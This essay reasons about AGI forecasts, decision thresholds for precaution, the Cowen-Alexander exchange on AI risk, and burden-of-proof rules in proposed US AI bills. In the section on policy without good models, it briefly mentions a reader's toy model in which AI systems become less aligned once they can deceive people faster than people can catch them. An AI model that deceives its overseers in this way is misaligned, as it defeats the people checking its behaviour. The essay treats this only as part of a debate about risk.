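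Forecasters do get feedback on shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts, which critics had dismissed as hype, were also too low. These results are a modest reason to discount surveys that give late dates for AGI, because people who misjudge the next 18 months can still be right about whether a deep idea is missing.

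Forecasters who expect to raise the probability they give to superintelligent AI arriving by a given date should raise it now, by as much as they expect to. After that, they should expect news to leave it unchanged on average, with a higher chance of a change in one direction offset by larger changes in the other. They should therefore not expect to keep moving their dates closer, even though Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as next year.

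### Whether any single number is justified

Some philosophers would reject this exercise because they think evidence this poor doesn't justify 42%, or any other single number. They think a reasonable person should instead hold a range, called an imprecise probability. In the table, someone might accept any probability from 10% to 50% that scale is enough and from 10% to 60% that a theory is missing, with the remainder going to a few missing ideas. The forecast then ranges from 23% to about 57%.

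A range shows how much the answer depends on judgement. It also prevents false agreement, since two people can both say 42% for different reasons. But the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number, because choosing 23% over 20% is no easier to defend than choosing 42% over 40%. A cautious person may also keep widening the range until it covers nearly everything, and then no outcome could count against it. Todd could find out who had been too slow only because people had committed to specific forecasts.

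The better reply is that people can give a single probability without claiming to know more than they do. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin gives heads 50%. Someone about to toss a bent coin, with no idea which way it is biased, may also say 50%. After ten heads in a row, the first person should still say about 50%, while the second, using Laplace's rule, should say 92%. The second person knew less about their coin from the start, so the same evidence changed their estimate more.

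The 42% forecast resembles the bent coin case. If the forecaster learned for certain that scale is enough, they would move to 80%, and if they learned that it isn't, they would move to 25%. They give the first possibility a 30% chance and the second 70%, so the weighted average is about 42%.

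## Why the burden differs for believing and for acting

A forecaster can give AGI a 42% chance of arriving within ten years and stop there, because, as Hahn and Oaksford pointed out, a belief doesn't need a threshold. But a government considering whether to prepare for AGI has to decide how probable it must be before preparing is worth the cost. The government can't avoid that decision by waiting for proof, because it remains unprepared while it waits.

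### The threshold for action

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, which has a probability $p$ of happening otherwise. On average the precaution saves $pL$, so it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2%. At 3%, someone who took it in 100 such situations would spend 100 and avoid about three losses, worth 150 in total. The precaution would be unnecessary about 97 times, but taking it would still be the right policy. If it works only half the time, the threshold rises to 4%.

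Comparing the two possible errors gives the same 2%. Taking the precaution needlessly loses 1, while omitting it when it was needed produces a net loss of 49 (the loss of 50, minus the 1 saved). The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 1/50.

Legal standards of proof fit this calculation. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard.

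### Preparing for AGI and betting on scaling

Here are three policies a government might consider, with invented costs. Each would prevent a loss of 50 if AGI arrived within ten years.

| Policy | Cost | Worth doing if the probability of AGI is above |
|---|---|---|
| Write an emergency plan for sudden job losses | 1 | 2% |
| Retrain much of the workforce in advance | 10 | 20% |
| Halt AI research for years | 30 | 60% |

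Someone who puts the probability at 10% should support the emergency plan and oppose the other two policies. They can prepare for AGI while thinking it unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Bouchard, whose estimate was below 0.1%, could reasonably reject all three. But the lack of proof that AGI is coming is no reason to reject the plan, because it doesn't show that the probability is below 2%.

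Preparations are useful whatever method produces AGI, but an investment in scaling pays off only if scaling is enough. That possibility accounted for only 24 percentage points of the forecaster's 42%. If the investor's chosen company then has an even chance of earning the profits, the investment has a 12% chance of paying off. An investor who would otherwise lose everything needs a return of more than 8.3 times the stake to expect a profit. If the company could resell its data centres for half their cost, a return of about 4.7 times the stake would be enough.

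The size of the bet matters too. At ten times the stake, the bet makes an average profit of 20%, but it fails 88% of the time. Anyone who put all their money into one such bet after another would soon have nothing, much like the typical player in Peters's gamble. The Kelly criterion gives the share of a person's wealth to stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets:

$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b}$$

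Here $b$, the profit per unit staked, is 9, so $f$ is about 2%. The forecast therefore justifies staking only about a fiftieth of one's wealth on scaling, even though it also justifies retraining much of the workforce.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In 2023 two bloggers debated what to do about existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it kills everyone) when nobody can predict the outcome. People reason in the same ways about whether AGI will arrive.

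The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, no one had much idea what would follow. The press helped to bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen held that anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He warned that people who argue about AI at length talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". They also grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, he argued, because destroying is easier than creating, which makes disaster easier to describe.

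Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that Cowen had gone from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". To show that the second doesn't follow from the first, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People wouldn't be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so our starting estimate of the risk should be very low. Alexander answered that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor and get a rate near 100%, and Cowen had given no reason to prefer his reference class. Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But anyone can lower extinction's share by adding harmless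 outcomes to the list, such as aliens handing out gingerbread. Alexander also rejected the rule that an unproved risk counts as zero. He recalled doctors who said early in the COVID pandemic that there was "no evidence" the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule of saying 50% when totally uncertain is no better, since the answer changes with the wording of the question. He didn't rely on it himself, and after long thought put the risk of extinction at 33%. His complaint that Cowen gave no number is much stronger. Cowen called the risk a "distant possibility", which Alexander said could mean 33%, 5–10% or 1%. If the threshold for acting is 2%, a 1% risk and a 5% risk lead to opposite decisions.

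### The best case for Cowen

Cowen's point about long arguments is a good one if put in terms of evidence. If clever people could write a convincing story of disaster whether or not a disaster was coming, the existence of such stories has a likelihood ratio near 1, so nobody should become more worried just because the stories are numerous or detailed. But ignoring them only returns a person to their prior probability of disaster, which may be well above zero. The total risk can still be high when each specific scenario is unlikely, because the probabilities add up. If 15 of 100 equally likely futures are disastrous, the risk is 15%.

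Cowen's best argument, which Alexander's reply doesn't address, compares the available options. People would refuse to board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land, because they could stay on the ground. Cowen thinks they have no such choice with AI, since the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Those who hold AI back would still face an unpredictable future, without AI's help against other dangers, and China might take the lead. If he is right, uncertainty is a reason against slowing down as well as against going ahead.

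This is a serious reason to think that slowing AI would be harmful. But it also depends on forecasts about China and what AI can do, and Cowen makes another forecast when he writes that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. If he dismisses the pessimists' forecasts because no one can foresee the future, he can't rely on his own.

Cowen is less opposed to precaution than the exchange suggests. He supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a 2026 podcast, lists him among the signatories of a statement urging economists and policymakers to "act now" to understand AI's economic effects and build guardrails. Someone agnostic about the future can consistently support both, because neither requires much sacrifice. But he objects to more drastic measures. According to the summary of an interview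 in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he believes worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### Policy without good models

In the same interview, Cowen asked why nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, when epidemics and climate change have many models that scientists test against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the request, and one reader built a simple model in response. In it, AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once they can deceive people faster than people can catch them. The reader sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Another reader thought that any such model would be a "pretense of knowledge". That view fits Cowen's agnosticism better than his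 own request does, though a model can still expose assumptions to criticism.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further by comparing AI forecasts to the budgets that city politicians draw up for a new railway. Supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until the spreadsheet supports them, and residents who aren't traffic experts can't find the fault. Running made-up numbers through a model doesn't make them any less made up. The author accepts cheap, general preparation like Finland's for unknown crises, but wants much stronger evidence before governments take drastic action on AI.

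One objection to the threshold rule is that it can justify acting on probabilities too small to estimate. If someone claims that a loss would be a million times the cost of preventing it, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify acting, but no one can tell one in a million from one in a billion. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Probabilities that small shouldn't decide policy, particularly because someone could argue on equally thin evidence that the precaution would cause the disaster. The objection has much less force against a threshold of 2% or 20%, where people can compare the estimate with past cases.

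A commenter on the post replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and may have no better evidence behind it. The author answered that the money could go to other causes with proven benefits. That is a fair point about charity, but it applies less well to a regulator, who must either let a company release a model or stop it.

Another commenter pointed out that anyone who picks the cause with the highest estimated benefit will tend to pick an overestimate. They suggested that if the evidence for one cause is ten times less certain than for another, the estimate for it should count for about a hundredth as much. A standard statistical correction has this effect. If the average cause does no good, a person should keep only the fraction

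$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of an estimate, where $\tau$ is the typical variation in true benefits and $\sigma$ is the typical error in the estimate. With $\tau$ at 1, an estimate with an error of 10 keeps about 1% of its value, and one with an error of 100 keeps about 0.01%. This seems the right way to treat weak models. It discounts them heavily, but a very large benefit can survive the discount, whereas a fixed bar for evidence would exclude it without any comparison.

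### How a law assigns the burden

A legislature can decide in advance who loses when the evidence is poor. According to Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced AI model. If no one can tell whether a model is safe, the developer can't release it, so the developer has the burden of persuasion. Independent verification organisations would test the models and supply much of the evidence. The bill is only a proposal, but Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach.

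A presumption against releasing advanced models doesn't imply that most of them are dangerous. Schiff's reasons, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), concern the harm of waiting. Schiff argues that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, puts more of the burden on the government. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that under the July version a developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or at release. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that verifiers would assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore have to defend its procedures but would not need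 approval for each model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. If the evidence were unclear and the Secretary did nothing, people could use the model.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, lies between these. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, and would allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. The government would produce the evidence itself. State laws require less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

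A law that assigns the burden of proof must also set the standard of proof. No developer can prove that a model will never do serious harm, so a workable standard has to be weaker, such as good evidence that the risk is below some level. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in 1,000 tasks. The chance that it would complete 3,000 test tasks without serious harm is about 5%, so a clean record on that many tests is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. To show equally well that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean tests, all of them resembling real use. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, says that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Until they do, a strict approval standard could amount to a ban, and a lax one could make approval a formality.

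### When delay is also a risk

The economist John Cochrane, the guest on the Cato Institute podcast, would reverse the burden. He presumes that markets work, so anyone who wants to regulate AI must document a market failure and show that the regulation would fix it without creating failures of its own. He expects officials with the power to approve models to use it for censorship and to protect established businesses. He also thinks precaution has done great harm before, because vague fears stopped nuclear power for a generation and left the world with a climate problem, and Europe lost a generation of benefits by rejecting genetically modified food.

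Cochrane would rather respond to problems as they appear, as people did with aeroplanes. This works well when early accidents are small enough to learn from, and it may work for job losses that build up over several years. It works badly for sudden or irreversible harms.

His examples do show that "better safe than sorry" can support opposite policies. Suppose a country's models have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a less careful rival's have a 1% chance. A delay lowers the country's own risk to 2%, but it lets the rival get ahead, which raises the rival's risk to 5%. The total risk rises from about 6% to about 7%. If the rival's risk rises only to 2%, the total falls to about 4%, and the delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. People who favour delay should therefore estimate how rivals will respond, and people who oppose it shouldn't assume the worst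 response.

Testing can sometimes serve both sides. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 3%. Releasing it untested loses about 11 on average, so holding it back is better. Now add a test that passes every safe model, catches 90% of dangerous ones and reduces the result by 1 whether or not the model passes. Testing the model and releasing it if it passes gains about 15 on average. If the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, this approach loses about 3 on average, and holding the model back is again better.
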